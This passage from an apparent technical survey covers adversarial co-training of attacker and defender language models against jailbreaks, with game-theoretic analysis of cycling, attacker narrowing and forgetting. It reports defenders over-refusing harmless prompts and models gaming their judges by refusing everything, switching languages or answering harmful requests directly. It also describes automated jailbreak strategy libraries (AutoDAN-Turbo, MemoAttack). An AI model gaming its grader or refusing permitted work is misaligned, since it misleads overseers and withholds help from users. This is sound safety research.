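Paulus and colleagues describe a less obvious version of this problem in AdvGame, their co-training method. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt, while the judge that grades its answer sees only the original request. On harmless requests, the attacker earns reward when the defender seems to dodge the question. If the attacker replaces a question about cooking with one about gardening, the defender can answer the new question properly and still seem to the judge to have dodged the original. AdvGame therefore uses a separate check that compares each rewrite with the original. A rewrite that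 fails this check always loses to one that passes, and the defender learns nothing from its answers to the failed rewrite.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that attackers often answered the harmful request themselves instead of writing a prompt to send to the defender. Their system scores the attacker's prompt separately from the defender's response, and it sets the prompt's score to zero if the prompt contains code blocks, headings or numbered lists, which are signs of this behaviour. GPT-Red's automatic checks prevent another kind of cheating, in which the attacker violates the threat model.

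The defender's simplest way to exploit the scoring is to refuse everything, so training includes harmless requests. The defender may also switch to another language that the judge grades less reliably, so Bullwinkel and colleagues give a response to an English request zero reward when more than 30% of its letters are non-Latin. TriPlay-RL discourages plain refusals, even of harmful requests, by scoring an unsafe response −1, a plain refusal 0, and a safe response that offers useful guidance 1.

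For agents, the equivalent remedy is separate credit for finishing the user's task, as in GPT-Red's training.

### Why the game stops being zero-sum

These remedies change the structure of the game. The table gives simplified payoffs for a valid prompt injection against an agent.

| Outcome | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows the planted instructions | +1 | −1 |
| The agent ignores them and finishes the task | −1 | +1 |
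| The agent refuses and abandons the task | −1 | −1 |

The game is general-sum rather than zero-sum because the players' payoffs don't add up to zero in every row. A refusal that abandons the task penalizes both players, since the attacker fails to redirect the agent and the user gets no work done.

As a result, the attacker is no longer trained to minimize the defender's score. It gets no reward for text that merely makes the agent give up, although a real attacker might want to disrupt the user's work. The safety guarantee that Liu and colleagues proved for their zero-sum game also no longer applies, because it relied on the attacker always choosing the prompt that gives the defender the lowest score.

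AdvGame deals with this by rewarding the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. The defender has the opposite goals, so both kinds of mistake affect each side's reward. Gibberish helps neither side, because it is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection.

### AdvGame: judging answers in pairs

AdvGame trains the attacker and defender with linked objectives, each combining the model's own reward with a penalty for drifting from its reference model. The average of this penalty over a model's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities are from the reference model's.

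In each step, the attacker rewrites a request in two ways, and the defender answers each rewrite twice. The judge picks the better answer to each rewrite. It then compares the two rewrites using those answers, so the attacker trains against a slightly improved version of the defender.

On harmful requests, the judge favors answers that engage with the user and offer safe, related information. On its scale of 0 to 10, its instructions give a simple refusal 3–5 and an excellent deflection 8–10. The judge scores two answers side by side, but training uses only which one is better. Paulus and colleagues argue that language models are better at such comparisons than at giving consistent absolute scores.

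To learn from these choices, AdvGame uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward R, and that the judge prefers y to y′ with probability

$$P(y\succ y')=\sigma\big(R(x,y)-R(x,y')\big)$$

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Under the KL penalty, the best possible defender π satisfies

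$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+C(x)$$

C(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when the method compares two answers. Substituting the second formula into the first gives a loss that needs only the preferred answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l:

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

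Lowering this loss makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. The attacker trains on the same loss, with pairs of rewrites instead of pairs of answers.

The table shows AdvGame's results for two small models, before and after training. The first three rows give attack success rates, where lower is better. For the other rows, higher is better.

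| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, precomputed attacks (%) | 31.6 → 4.7 | 25.0 → 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak attacks (%) | 69.6 → 8.5 | 58.6 → 6.4 |
| DAN attacks (%) | 36.3 → 10.3 | 49.3 → 42.0 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts answered (%) | 100.0 → 94.4 | 98.8 → 69.9 |
| XSTest, harmless prompts answered (%) | 82.4 → 81.2 | 84.4 → 88.0 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 71.8 → 71.8 | 69.3 → 69.1 |
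| BBH, reasoning | 68.1 → 64.5 | 71.7 → 71.8 |
| ArenaHard, open-ended requests | 55.5 → 61.3 | 33.6 → 41.0 |

The Llama defender refused many more of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, which are built to look like jailbreaks, but it did slightly better on XSTest, whose prompts merely contain alarming words. Paulus and colleagues think the Llama attacker was too weak to write convincing harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. If so, over-refusal depends on the attacker as well as on the reward.

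A low attack success rate can hide severe over-refusal. Paulus and colleagues also tested the defender from the lifelong safety alignment experiment. WildJailbreak's attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, but the defender answered 11.2% of the harmless prompts and scored 4.4 on ArenaHard.

AdvGame also helped against attacks that search for weaknesses in the finished defender. PAIR's success rate against the Qwen model fell from 45.0% to 7.2%. GCG adds an optimised and usually unreadable string to the request, and its success rate fell from 61.6% to 25.3%. Self-RedTeam's defender did slightly better against GCG, at 23.4%. AdvGame's attacker writes only readable text, so its defender was never trained against such strings.

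### Which parts of AdvGame matter

Paulus and colleagues tested changes to the method one at a time on the Qwen model. When the attacker learned only to format its output correctly, not to attack better, the resulting defender was as useful as with the full method but easier to attack successfully.

When absolute scores replaced comparisons, both models received higher rewards during training, but the finished defender was less safe and less useful. The higher rewards came from a different judge and probably reflected reward hacking. Using a judge with 7 billion parameters instead of 32 billion also raised the rewards, and Paulus and colleagues suspect the same cause. Rising rewards are therefore poor evidence that training is working unless a different judge confirms the improvement.

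The choice of model to generate the training text also had a large effect. AdvGame normally samples from a running average of each model's recent parameters instead of from the current model. This is called off-policy sampling because the model that generates the text differs from the one being updated. The team also tested GRPO, the group-based method that many other co-training systems use. The table shows attack success rates.

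| Update method and source of text | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, averaged model | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| DPO, current model | 19.9% | 49.5% |
| GRPO, averaged model | 33.6% | 55.6% |
| GRPO, current model | 14.9% | 22.3% |

Averaging made models trained with DPO much safer and models trained with GRPO much less safe. Paulus and colleagues think averaging stops DPO from overreacting to recent changes. DPO can learn from answers that another model wrote, whereas GRPO works best on the current model's own samples. GRPO was also unstable in their experiments, though they say better tuning or reward design might fix the instability.

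### AdvGRPO: several rewards at once

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft got stable training from GRPO. Their method, AdvGRPO, uses GPT-4.1 to score several qualities from 0 to 10 and combines the scores into four rewards, each between 0 and 1.

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Attack success | intent match × (harm + detail) / 200 |
| Attack prompt | faithfulness × (use of assigned strategy + coherence) / 200 |
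| Attacker's reasoning | commitment × (conciseness + faithfulness) / 200 |
| Helpfulness | intent match × detail / 100 |

Each formula multiplies its scores, so the reward is zero if the first score is zero. A fluent attack on the wrong topic, for example, gets no reward because its faithfulness score is zero. The third reward applies only to attackers that reason before they write, and it stops them from abandoning the task while reasoning.

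On harmful requests, the defender earns 1 minus the attack-success reward, and on harmless ones it earns the helpfulness reward. If a safe but detailed answer to a harmful request scores 5 for intent match, 0 for harm and 8 for detail, the attacker earns 0.2 and the defender earns 0.8. A flat refusal earns the defender almost 1, so this scoring gives it less reason to offer safe alternatives than AdvGame's scoring does.

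Adding the rewards before comparing samples can hide differences in an important reward. Suppose only one of four attacks makes progress, with attack-success rewards of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. That attack is also clumsily worded, so the attack-prompt rewards are 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. AdvGRPO gives the attack-prompt reward half weight, which makes the totals 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. GRPO would then discourage the only attack that made progress.

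AdvGRPO instead uses a method called GDPO, which normalises each reward c separately within the group before adding them:

$$z_{c,i}=\frac{r_{c,i}-\mu_c}{\sigma_c},\qquad A_i=\operatorname{norm}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,z_{c,i}\Big)$$

Here μ_c and σ_c are the group's mean and standard deviation for that reward, w_c is its weight, and the outer normalisation runs over the whole batch. In the example, the promising attack now scores 1.73 − 0.5 × 1.73 = 0.87 before the outer normalisation and the others score −0.29 each, so training favours the attack that made progress.

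### Training the attacker first

AdvGRPO also trains the attacker in stages. The attacker first learns to write single prompts against a frozen GPT-4.1. It can then train on conversations of up to three turns, in which it receives each reply before writing its next message and gets a separate reward for each turn. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, training raised a 14-billion-parameter attacker's success rate against GPT-4.1 from 23.3% to 79.1% with single prompts, and from 59.1% to 90.0% in conversations of up to five turns.

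Removing a model's safety training did not replace the need for this preparation. Models altered in this way had success rates between 2.5% and 52.5%, so being willing to write attacks is evidently not enough.

Co-training then alternates between training the attacker and training the defender every ten steps. The published defenders trained only against single-prompt attackers, so their results don't measure the value of the multi-turn stage for defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that without a prepared attacker, the defender quickly dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones.

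Three parts of the method were removed or weakened one at a time, with three training runs per version. The table gives the average attack success rate in per cent and the standard deviation across runs.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 |
| Rewards added before normalising | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 |
| Models alternate every step | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 |
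| No attacker preparation | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 |

The full method had the lowest average on all three tests, but most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The evidence for attacker preparation is somewhat stronger than the evidence for the other two parts. On WildJailbreak, the versions without separate normalisation or attacker preparation also varied far more from run to run, though this is a rough estimate from three runs. Every version trained stably, so none of these parts alone explains why GRPO worked here and not in AdvGame.

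A larger attacker also seemed to produce a more robust defender. The next table compares Qwen2.5-7B before and after training against attackers of two sizes.

| Test | Before | 7B attacker | 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks (%) | 18.8 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| WildJailbreak attacks (%) | 85.9 | 31.7 | 21.2 |
| DAN attacks (%) | 39.3 | 25.7 | 24.0 |
| WildGuardTest attacks (%) | 23.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
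| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts answered (%) | 99.2 | 95.6 | 88.8 |
| XSTest, harmless prompts answered (%) | 95.6 | 95.6 | 93.6 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 73.5 | 73.4 | 73.3 |

Each defender comes from a single run. The differences on HarmBench and WildJailbreak are large compared with the spread in the previous table, but those on DAN and WildGuardTest could easily be due to chance. The defender trained against the larger attacker also refused more harmless prompts, so some of its extra robustness may be general caution. General knowledge barely changed for either defender.

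### How the choice of judge changes the results

AdvGame and AdvGRPO started from the same Qwen model, but their papers report very different scores for it before any co-training. Paulus and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether responses were harmful, while Bullwinkel and colleagues used the classifier recommended for each benchmark. HarmBench attacks succeeded more often in the first paper (31.6% of the time) than in the second (18.8%), but WildJailbreak attacks succeeded less often in the first (69.6%) than in the second (85.9%). The difference in judges is the most obvious cause, though other details of the tests may also have differed.

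This undermines direct comparisons between the two methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their AdvGRPO defenders answer more of XSTest's harmless prompts than AdvGame's defender, whose scores they copied from the AdvGame paper. Their defender trained against the 7B attacker scored 95.6%, and AdvGame's scored 81.2%. But the untrained model had already scored 95.6% in their test and 82.4% in AdvGame's. Training left AdvGRPO's score unchanged and lowered AdvGame's by 1.2 points, so nearly all of the 14.4-point gap existed before training.

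The same adjustment affects the safety results. Both papers report a final HarmBench rate of 4.7% (for AdvGRPO, this is the defender with the 14B attacker). That is a reduction of 85% for AdvGame and 75% for AdvGRPO. On WildJailbreak, the reductions are 88% and 75%, respectively. These figures favour AdvGame, but even relative reductions can depend on the judge, so a fair comparison would need the same judge to grade both defenders.

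## Why alternating training can cycle, narrow or forget

Even with a perfect judge, co-training may not produce a robust defender, because each model trains against its opponent's current behavior, which then changes. Game theorists have studied this kind of process since the 1950s, and its failures can appear even in very small games.

### Best responses and equilibrium

A best response is a strategy that earns a player as much as possible against a given strategy of the opponent. The two strategies in a Nash equilibrium are best responses to each other. If u_i is player i's payoff, s_i* its equilibrium strategy and s_j* the opponent's, then for both players

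$$u_i(s_i^*,\,s_j^*)\ \ge\ u_i(s_i,\,s_j^*)\quad\text{for every alternative } s_i$$

A pure strategy is a single fixed choice, and a mixed strategy is a random choice among pure strategies with set probabilities. Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies, but every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. In a finite zero-sum game, all equilibria give the same payoff, called the value of the game.

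### A game with three attack styles

Suppose an attacker can use three styles of jailbreak: role-play, translation and technical jargon. The defender can guard against any two but must leave the third open. An attack succeeds if it uses the open style and fails otherwise.

The defender starts with role-play open, so the attacker's best response is role-play, which succeeds every time. The defender then guards role-play but has to leave another style open, such as translation. The attacker switches to translation, the defender guards that and opens jargon, and the attacker switches to jargon. When the defender guards jargon, it may reopen role-play and restart the cycle. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because the defender can do better by changing whenever an attack succeeds, and the attacker can do better by changing whenever one fails.

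In this loop, a developer would measure an attack success rate of 0% after each of the defender's turns and 100% after each of the attacker's, and the defender would be no better in round 100 than in round 1.

The defender does better by choosing which style to leave open at random, with probability 1/3 each. Any attack then succeeds a third of the time. Unequal probabilities would be worse because they would leave some style open more than a third of the time, and the attacker would choose that one. The attacker can also guarantee a success rate of 1/3 by choosing uniformly at random, so the value of the game is 1/3.

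This is still a weak defence against repeated attempts. If the defender draws a new open style before each one, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5=\tfrac{211}{243}\approx 87\%$$

If the defender picks one defense at random and keeps it, as a company does when it releases a single trained model, the attacker can try each style in turn and will succeed by the third attempt.

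### Forgetting and lack of capacity

An attack style can start working again for two reasons, which need different remedies. The first is forgetting. Suppose the defender could guard against all three styles, but training on translation attacks undid what it had learned about role-play. Saving past attacks and continuing to train on all three styles fixes this, because the defender learns to guard against them all and the attack success rate falls to zero.

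If the defender really can guard only two styles, the same memory doesn't solve the problem, because training on all three at once still leaves one open. The best the defender can do is the random mix, which fails a third of the time. In a language model, the limit might come from the model's size or from how much over-refusal its developer will accept, since some harmless role-play looks much like an attack.

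A memory of past attacks also doesn't directly prepare the defender for attack styles that were absent from training. If the memory contains no ciphers and an attacker starts using them after the model's release, the outcome depends on how well the defender generalises from the other styles.

Developers could distinguish forgetting from a lack of capacity by training a fresh copy of the original model on all the stored attacks together. If the copy resists them all and remains useful, the model had enough capacity and the co-trained defender forgot. If the copy also fails, the cause could be limited capacity or too little training.

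### A linear classifier that never settles

The three-style game cycles because no fixed defender can guard everything. Balcan and colleagues proved that alternating training can fail to find a stable and robust defender even in a game where one exists.

Balcan and colleagues' defender is a linear classifier. It multiplies each feature x_i of an input by a weight w_i, adds the results, and uses the sign of the total to predict a label y, which is +1 or −1. The average value of feature i is yμ_i, so the features carry information about the label. Given the label, the features are independent of each other. The attacker can shift every feature by up to ε. Balcan and colleagues call feature i non-robust if |μ_i| is no larger than ε, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse the feature's average relationship with the label.

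The strongest attack on a classifier with weights w has a simple formula:

$$\delta=-\,y\,\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(w)$$

One of their experiments uses μ_i = 0.01 and ε = 0.02. Among inputs labelled +1, the feature averages 0.01, so an ordinary classifier gives it a positive weight. The attacker subtracts 0.02, which moves the average to −0.01, and a defender retrained on the attacked data gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then adds 0.02 to the original value instead, which moves the average to 0.03, and the defender returns to a positive weight. Each time the defender adapts to the last attack, the attacker can exploit the new weight by reversing the shift.

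Balcan and colleagues prove that a non-zero weight on a non-robust feature always flips or drops to zero in the next round. The total change in the weights is therefore at least

$$\lVert w^{(t+1)}-w^{(t)}\rVert^2\ \ge\sum_{|\mu_i|<\varepsilon}\big(w_i^{(t)}\big)^2$$

where t is the round. The weights can settle only if the defender stops relying on non-robust features. For data with one robust feature and many weak, non-robust ones, they prove that this doesn't happen if the weak features are numerous enough and training penalises large weights strongly enough. Together, the weak features predict the label of the attacked data too well for the defender to ignore them.

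At the equilibrium, the attacker shifts each non-robust feature by μ_i instead of the full ε. The feature then averages zero for both labels, so the defender gives it no weight and the attacker gains nothing by shifting it differently. Every equilibrium of this game has the same classifier, which is robust because it ignores all the features an attacker could reverse. The strongest attack on the current classifier is poor training data because it shifts features too far, which makes them informative again in the opposite direction.

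Because the best attack has a formula, the defender can also plan for it directly. Substituting the formula into the defender's loss gives

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\ 1-y\,w^{\top}x+\varepsilon\textstyle\sum_i|w_i|\big)\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where λ sets the penalty on large weights. Each unit of weight on feature i makes the classifier's predictions more secure by |μ_i| on average, but gives the attacker ε to take away. For a non-robust feature the cost is at least as large as the gain, so the best weight is zero. This method, which Balcan and colleagues call optimal adversarial training, prepares the defender for attacks on its new weights, whereas alternating training prepares it for attacks on its old ones.

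An experiment compared alternating training with a second method on artificial data with 2,000 weak features and one robust feature that matched the label 70% of the time. The classifier from alternating training was right on 100% of ordinary inputs but 0% of attacked ones. The classifier from the second method was right on 70% of both, the highest accuracy possible using the robust feature alone.

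In the second experiment, the defender had to tell handwritten zeros from ones when the attacker could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range. After ten rounds, accuracy under attack was about 20% with alternating training and 80% with the other method. The gap depended on how fully the defender adapted in each round. The two methods did about equally well when the defender took only one gradient step per round, but the accuracy of alternating training under attack fell by about 10 points with two steps and by almost 20 with three. Small updates apparently reduced the cycling by keeping the defender from adapting fully to the latest attack.

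Most of the theorem's assumptions fail for language models. A linear classifier has one weight per feature, but a language model can treat the same cue differently in different contexts. The proof also assumes both sides find an exact best response in every round, whereas in co-training each side makes a limited number of small updates and the attacker can use only the attacks it samples. Developers also cannot copy the method that worked for the linear classifier, because there is no formula for the worst prompt.

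The theorem therefore doesn't predict that co-trained language models will cycle. But a defender may still make the same underlying mistake if it learns to recognise surface features of recent attacks instead of the harm in a request. CHASE's first-round defender, which refused most safe prompts involving a game or a story, may have done this. If its attacker had moved away from fiction, later training might have reversed those refusals and made attacks that use fiction work again.

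### MAGIC's equilibrium argument

*MAGIC*'s target, in which the defender gives a best response to every possible prompt, is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. If r_D is the defender's reward for answering prompt y_A with y_D, the condition is

$$\pi_D^*(\cdot\mid y_A)\in\arg\max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}_{y_D\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid y_A)}\big[r_D(y_A,y_D)\big]\quad\text{for every } y_A$$

The attacker then chooses the prompts that earn it the most, given these responses.

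The safety theorem counts an answer as unsafe if its reward is negative. It assumes that for every prompt, the defender has a refusal or some other safe answer that scores at least zero. The proof takes one prompt at a time:

1. The highest reward available on this prompt is at least zero, because the safe answer is available.
2. A defender that sometimes gave an answer with a lower reward could raise its average by giving the highest-scoring answer instead.
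3. At equilibrium the defender can't raise its average, so every answer it might give earns the highest reward, which is at least zero.

MAGIC's scoring makes the assumption about refusals reasonable. The defender gets 1 for a safe answer or −1 for an unsafe one, then gains 0.5 if it chose correctly whether to refuse or loses 0.5 if it chose wrongly. A refusal that the judge considers safe therefore earns at least 0.5, even if the request was harmless.

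MAGIC's theorem is stronger than the one Liu and colleagues proved for their simultaneous game. Their theorem bounds the average reward on each prompt, and their proof treats the defender's response to a prompt as fixed. Suppose a defender samples its answers instead, and on one prompt 60% are safe, with a reward of 1, and 40% are unsafe, with a reward of −1. The average reward is 0.2, which satisfies Liu and colleagues' bound, but MAGIC's theorem rules out such a defender.

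If a defender met MAGIC's condition, no later attacker, however well adapted, could get an answer that the judge rated as unsafe. But the proof doesn't involve the attacker. It relies only on the assumption that the defender already gives a best answer to every possible prompt, and the theorem doesn't show that training against an attacker produces such a defender.

MAGIC acknowledges that language models generally can't reach an exact equilibrium, and it uses alternating updates to approximate one. A run of 200 steps with 64 prompts each exposes the defender to at most 12,800 rewrites, a tiny part of the space of possible prompts. The defender also can't perfect its answer to each prompt separately, because all its answers depend on the same parameters. Because a language model gives every possible answer a nonzero probability, the guarantee can't hold exactly for a model that samples its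 answers.

When the MAGIC team paired attackers and defenders from different stages of training, the contest gradually stabilised, which they interpret as an equilibrium. It could also be a local equilibrium, in which neither side can gain from a small change but one of them could gain from a large one. Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues (2018) point out in *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* that a local equilibrium can be arbitrarily far from a true one. They studied generative adversarial networks, where one network produces fake data and another tries to detect it, but attacker-defender training also relies on small gradient steps.

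Attacks from outside the training loop suggest that MAGIC's defender was well short of the equilibrium in the theorem. One of these attacks, TAP, explores a branching tree of prompt rewrites and discards the weak ones. It succeeded on 35.6% of test cases against this defender, down from 63.8% against the original model. At equilibrium, it would almost never succeed, except where the test judge disagreed with the training judge.

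### How attackers narrow

An attacker can become repetitive even when the defender doesn't change. Suppose role-play attacks succeed 62% of the time and all others 52%. The attacker's best response is to use role-play every time, although the alternatives are nearly as good. A defender trained on those attacks would see only role-play.

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, give a formal measure of this failure, which they call strategy collapse. It requires a list ℬ of attack types. If p_b is the share of attacks that belong to type b, the measure is the entropy of these shares divided by its maximum:

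$$\frac{H(p)}{\log|\mathcal{B}|}=\frac{-\sum_{b\in\mathcal{B}}p_b\log p_b}{\log|\mathcal{B}|}$$

The result is 1 if all types are equally common and 0 if the attacker uses only one. With three types and shares of 90%, 5% and 5%, it is 0.36. The attacker has collapsed if the result falls below a chosen threshold.

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested whether changes in the defender cause the narrowing. In each of 24 iterations, a 14-billion-parameter attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. It received a reward of 1 for each successful attack and 0 for each failure, with no reward for variety. In the first of three runs, the defender trained on successful attacks after every second iteration. The second run kept the defender frozen, and the third repeated the first with the attacker's learning rate halved.

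To measure diversity, Tava converted each attack into a vector that represents its meaning and averaged the distances between attacks on the same request. The table shows this average as a fraction of the untrained attacker's average. It also shows how many attacks succeeded against the original defender, so that all three attackers can be compared directly.

| Measure | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Co-trained, half learning rate |
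|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity after 12 iterations | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Diversity after 24 iterations | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Success after 12 iterations (%) | 50.0 | 61.1 | 16.3 |
| Success after 24 iterations (%) | 83.7 | 67.3 | 53.4 |

The attacker facing a frozen defender narrowed first, so narrowing doesn't require a changing defender. Updating the defender seems to have delayed the loss of diversity without preventing it, and by the end these two runs were too close to tell apart. Halving the learning rate preserved more diversity but produced a weaker attacker.

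The likely cause is the reward. In all 72 attacker updates from three earlier runs, the successful attacks were less varied than the full set of attacks, so rewarding only success pulled the attacker towards a narrower group each time. In each run, new attacks also succeeded about 13 or 14 percentage points more often if the most similar attack from the previous iteration had succeeded, and this advantage didn't shrink noticeably after the defender's updates.

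In the last four iterations, 83% to 88% of the co-trained attacker's prompts began with the same four words. Over the last six iterations, prompts with that opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%. The attacker had largely stopped producing attacks that still worked more than half the time, so the defender had few examples of them.

The evidence for a delay is weaker than the evidence for narrowing. Each setup had only one run, and the first two runs already differed in diversity after two iterations (0.915 and 1.074), before the defender had changed in either. Longer attacks also explain part of the measured decline, since adjusting for length raises the co-trained attacker's final diversity from 0.55 to 0.68.

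Tava's data also show that measuring collapse by attack family can miss narrowing within a family. In one of the earlier runs, the mix of families became more even during training, which would raise the normalised entropy and suggest that the attacker was becoming more varied. Yet attacks on the same request within a family grew more alike, with their average distance falling from 0.208 to 0.130.

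### Measuring forgetting

To measure forgetting, a developer replays old attacks against the current defender. Yu and colleagues start with the set ℋ of attacks that succeeded at an earlier time t₀ and calculate how much their success rate has risen by time t:

$$F(t_0,t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{H}_{t_0}}\big[\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)-\mathrm{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big]$$

ASR_t(x) is the probability that attack x causes the defender to give an unsafe answer at time t. If F exceeds a small tolerance, the defender has forgotten.

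Measuring forgetting from t₀ can hide it, because the set contains only attacks that had just worked, and their success rates have little room to rise. In the three-style game, role-play succeeds at the start, fails after the defender guards against it, and succeeds again when the defender drops that guard. Its success rate is 100% at both the start and the end, so F is zero, even though the rate rose from 0% to 100% after the defender had learned to resist role-play. A better test compares each attack's later success rates with its rate just after the defender trained on it.

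### Learning from the whole history

Alternating training can cycle because each side responds only to its opponent's latest strategy. The classic remedy, fictitious play, has each player respond to everything the opponent has done so far. George Brown proposed the method, and Robinson proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951) that it works for finite zero-sum games.

In the three-style game, the attacker counts how often the defender has left each style open and attacks the most common one. The defender counts the attacks and leaves open the style the attacker has used least. Both still switch between pure strategies, but over time each style accounts for about a third of the choices on both sides, which matches the equilibrium. Only these averages converge, and they do so slowly. The defender's latest strategy still leaves one style completely open, so a developer who kept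 only the final model would lose the benefit of averaging.

The order in which players update their beliefs can also matter. Berger, in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, notes that modern textbooks use a different order from Brown's. Brown's version allows a simple proof of convergence for a large class of games called nondegenerate ordinal potential games.

Robinson's proof covers only zero-sum games. Many co-training setups aren't zero-sum because they have separate rewards for format, variety or finishing a task. For games that aren't zero-sum, *On the convergence of fictitious play* (1998) proves that fictitious play generally can't converge cyclically to a mixed equilibrium in which both players use more than two pure strategies.

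McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, introduced a more selective method called double oracle. They wanted to plan a robot's path across a room where an opponent had hidden sensors. Listing every path was impractical, but finding the best path against known sensor positions was easy. Their algorithm keeps a pool of strategies for each player and repeats these steps:

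1. Solve the small game in which both players can use only the strategies in their pools. This gives each player a mixed strategy.
2. For each player, search all possible strategies for a best response to the opponent's mix.
3. Add any new best responses to the pools. If there are none, stop.

The table follows one run of this method on the three-style game. Each defender is identified by the style it leaves open.

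| Attacks in pool | Defenders in pool | Attack success in small game | Next addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Role-play | 100% | Defender open to translation |
| Role-play | Role-play, translation | 0% | Translation attack |
| Role-play, translation | Role-play, translation | 50% | Defender open to jargon |
| Role-play, translation | All three | 0% | Jargon attack |
| All three | All three | 33% | None |

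The success rate falls to zero twice before the method finds the true value of one third. Both times, the defender could stop every attack in the pool, but a search outside the pool immediately found one that always worked. Testing a co-trained defender only against attackers from its own training can produce the same false zero. Step 2 corresponds to training a fresh attacker against the finished defender, and double oracle can't stop until that search finds nothing better.

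McMahan and colleagues prove that the algorithm always reaches an equilibrium in a finite zero-sum game, because each round adds at least one strategy until the algorithm stops, and in the worst case the pools contain every strategy. In practice the pools can stay small. In one robot problem with 136 possible sensor placements, the method finished in 30 rounds and 10.5 seconds, while solving the full game directly took 2,835 seconds. Some games with many moves can still require exponentially many rounds.

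Exact best responses are impossible for neural networks, so population methods use approximate ones. They keep frozen models for each side and train each new model against a mixture of the other side's models. The methods differ in how they weight that mixture. Alternating training gives all the weight to the latest opponent, fictitious play weights all past opponents equally, and double oracle uses the weights from the small game's equilibrium.

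Parallel Nash Memory, which Oliehoek and colleagues applied to generative adversarial networks, follows the same steps as double oracle but searches for a good response with a fixed amount of computing power. It stops when the new responses no longer beat the current mixtures, which Oliehoek and colleagues call a resource-bounded equilibrium. If the search always comes within ε of the best possible payoff, neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. Without such a bound, the equilibrium shows only that this search found nothing better.

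Oliehoek and colleagues also warn that a player's worst-case payoff may not improve steadily as the pools grow, because an undiscovered strategy may do far more damage than any in the pool.

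## Keeping a memory of past attacks

An attack memory stores what past attackers found, which takes much less space than the frozen copies of earlier models that population methods keep. It can hold the texts of attacks, named strategies with a description of how each one works, and search statistics, such as how often each type of attack has succeeded.

Attackers and defenders use a memory of past attacks differently. An attacker uses it to find a working attack sooner, so strategies that have stopped working are of little use to it. A defender trains on stored attacks to avoid forgetting how to resist them. It can only forget defenses it has already learned, so attacks that no longer work are still worth keeping for the defender. A design's rule for deleting records matters as much as its rule for adding them.

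### AutoDAN-Turbo's strategy library

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a library of strategies that an attacker builds up without human help. A judge scores each of the target model's responses for harmfulness. During a warm-up stage, the library is empty and the attacker makes repeated attempts at each request.

The system then picks pairs of attempts at random from its log. When one attempt scored higher than the other, another model compares the two prompts and describes what the better one did differently. The library stores this description as a strategy, with a name, a short definition and the better prompt as an example. One strategy found this way combines an expert's endorsement with testimonials from ordinary users.

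The system indexes each strategy by a vector that represents the meaning of the target's response to the weaker prompt. When the target later gives a similar response, such as the same kind of refusal, the system retrieves the 2k closest entries and gives the attacker the k that raised the score most. If it finds only strategies that have scored poorly, it prompts the attacker to avoid them and devise a new one. The system adds new strategies to the library throughout the run and never removes old ones.

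AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 88.5% of the time against GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and 93.4% of the time with seven added strategies from published papers. But a lucky jump in the score can keep a weak strategy near the top of the ranking, because a single comparison can create an entry and the entry's rank depends on the improvement in that comparison.

### MemoAttack: retiring strategies that stop working

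Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* that if strategies are only ever added to an attack library, it fills up with redundant and outdated ones, and lucky successes become hard to tell from useful methods. Their system, MemoAttack, records how each strategy performs every time the attacker uses it.

At each step of an attack, MemoAttack chooses whether to reuse a stored strategy, mutate one, or invent a new one. It favours reuse when known strategies are working and invention when the search has stalled. A new strategy starts as a candidate and becomes active once there is enough evidence that it helps. If its results decline, the system retires it but occasionally tries it again. A retired strategy that works returns to active use, while the system permanently eliminates one that keeps failing. When space runs short,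 the system deletes eliminated strategies and the oldest retired ones.

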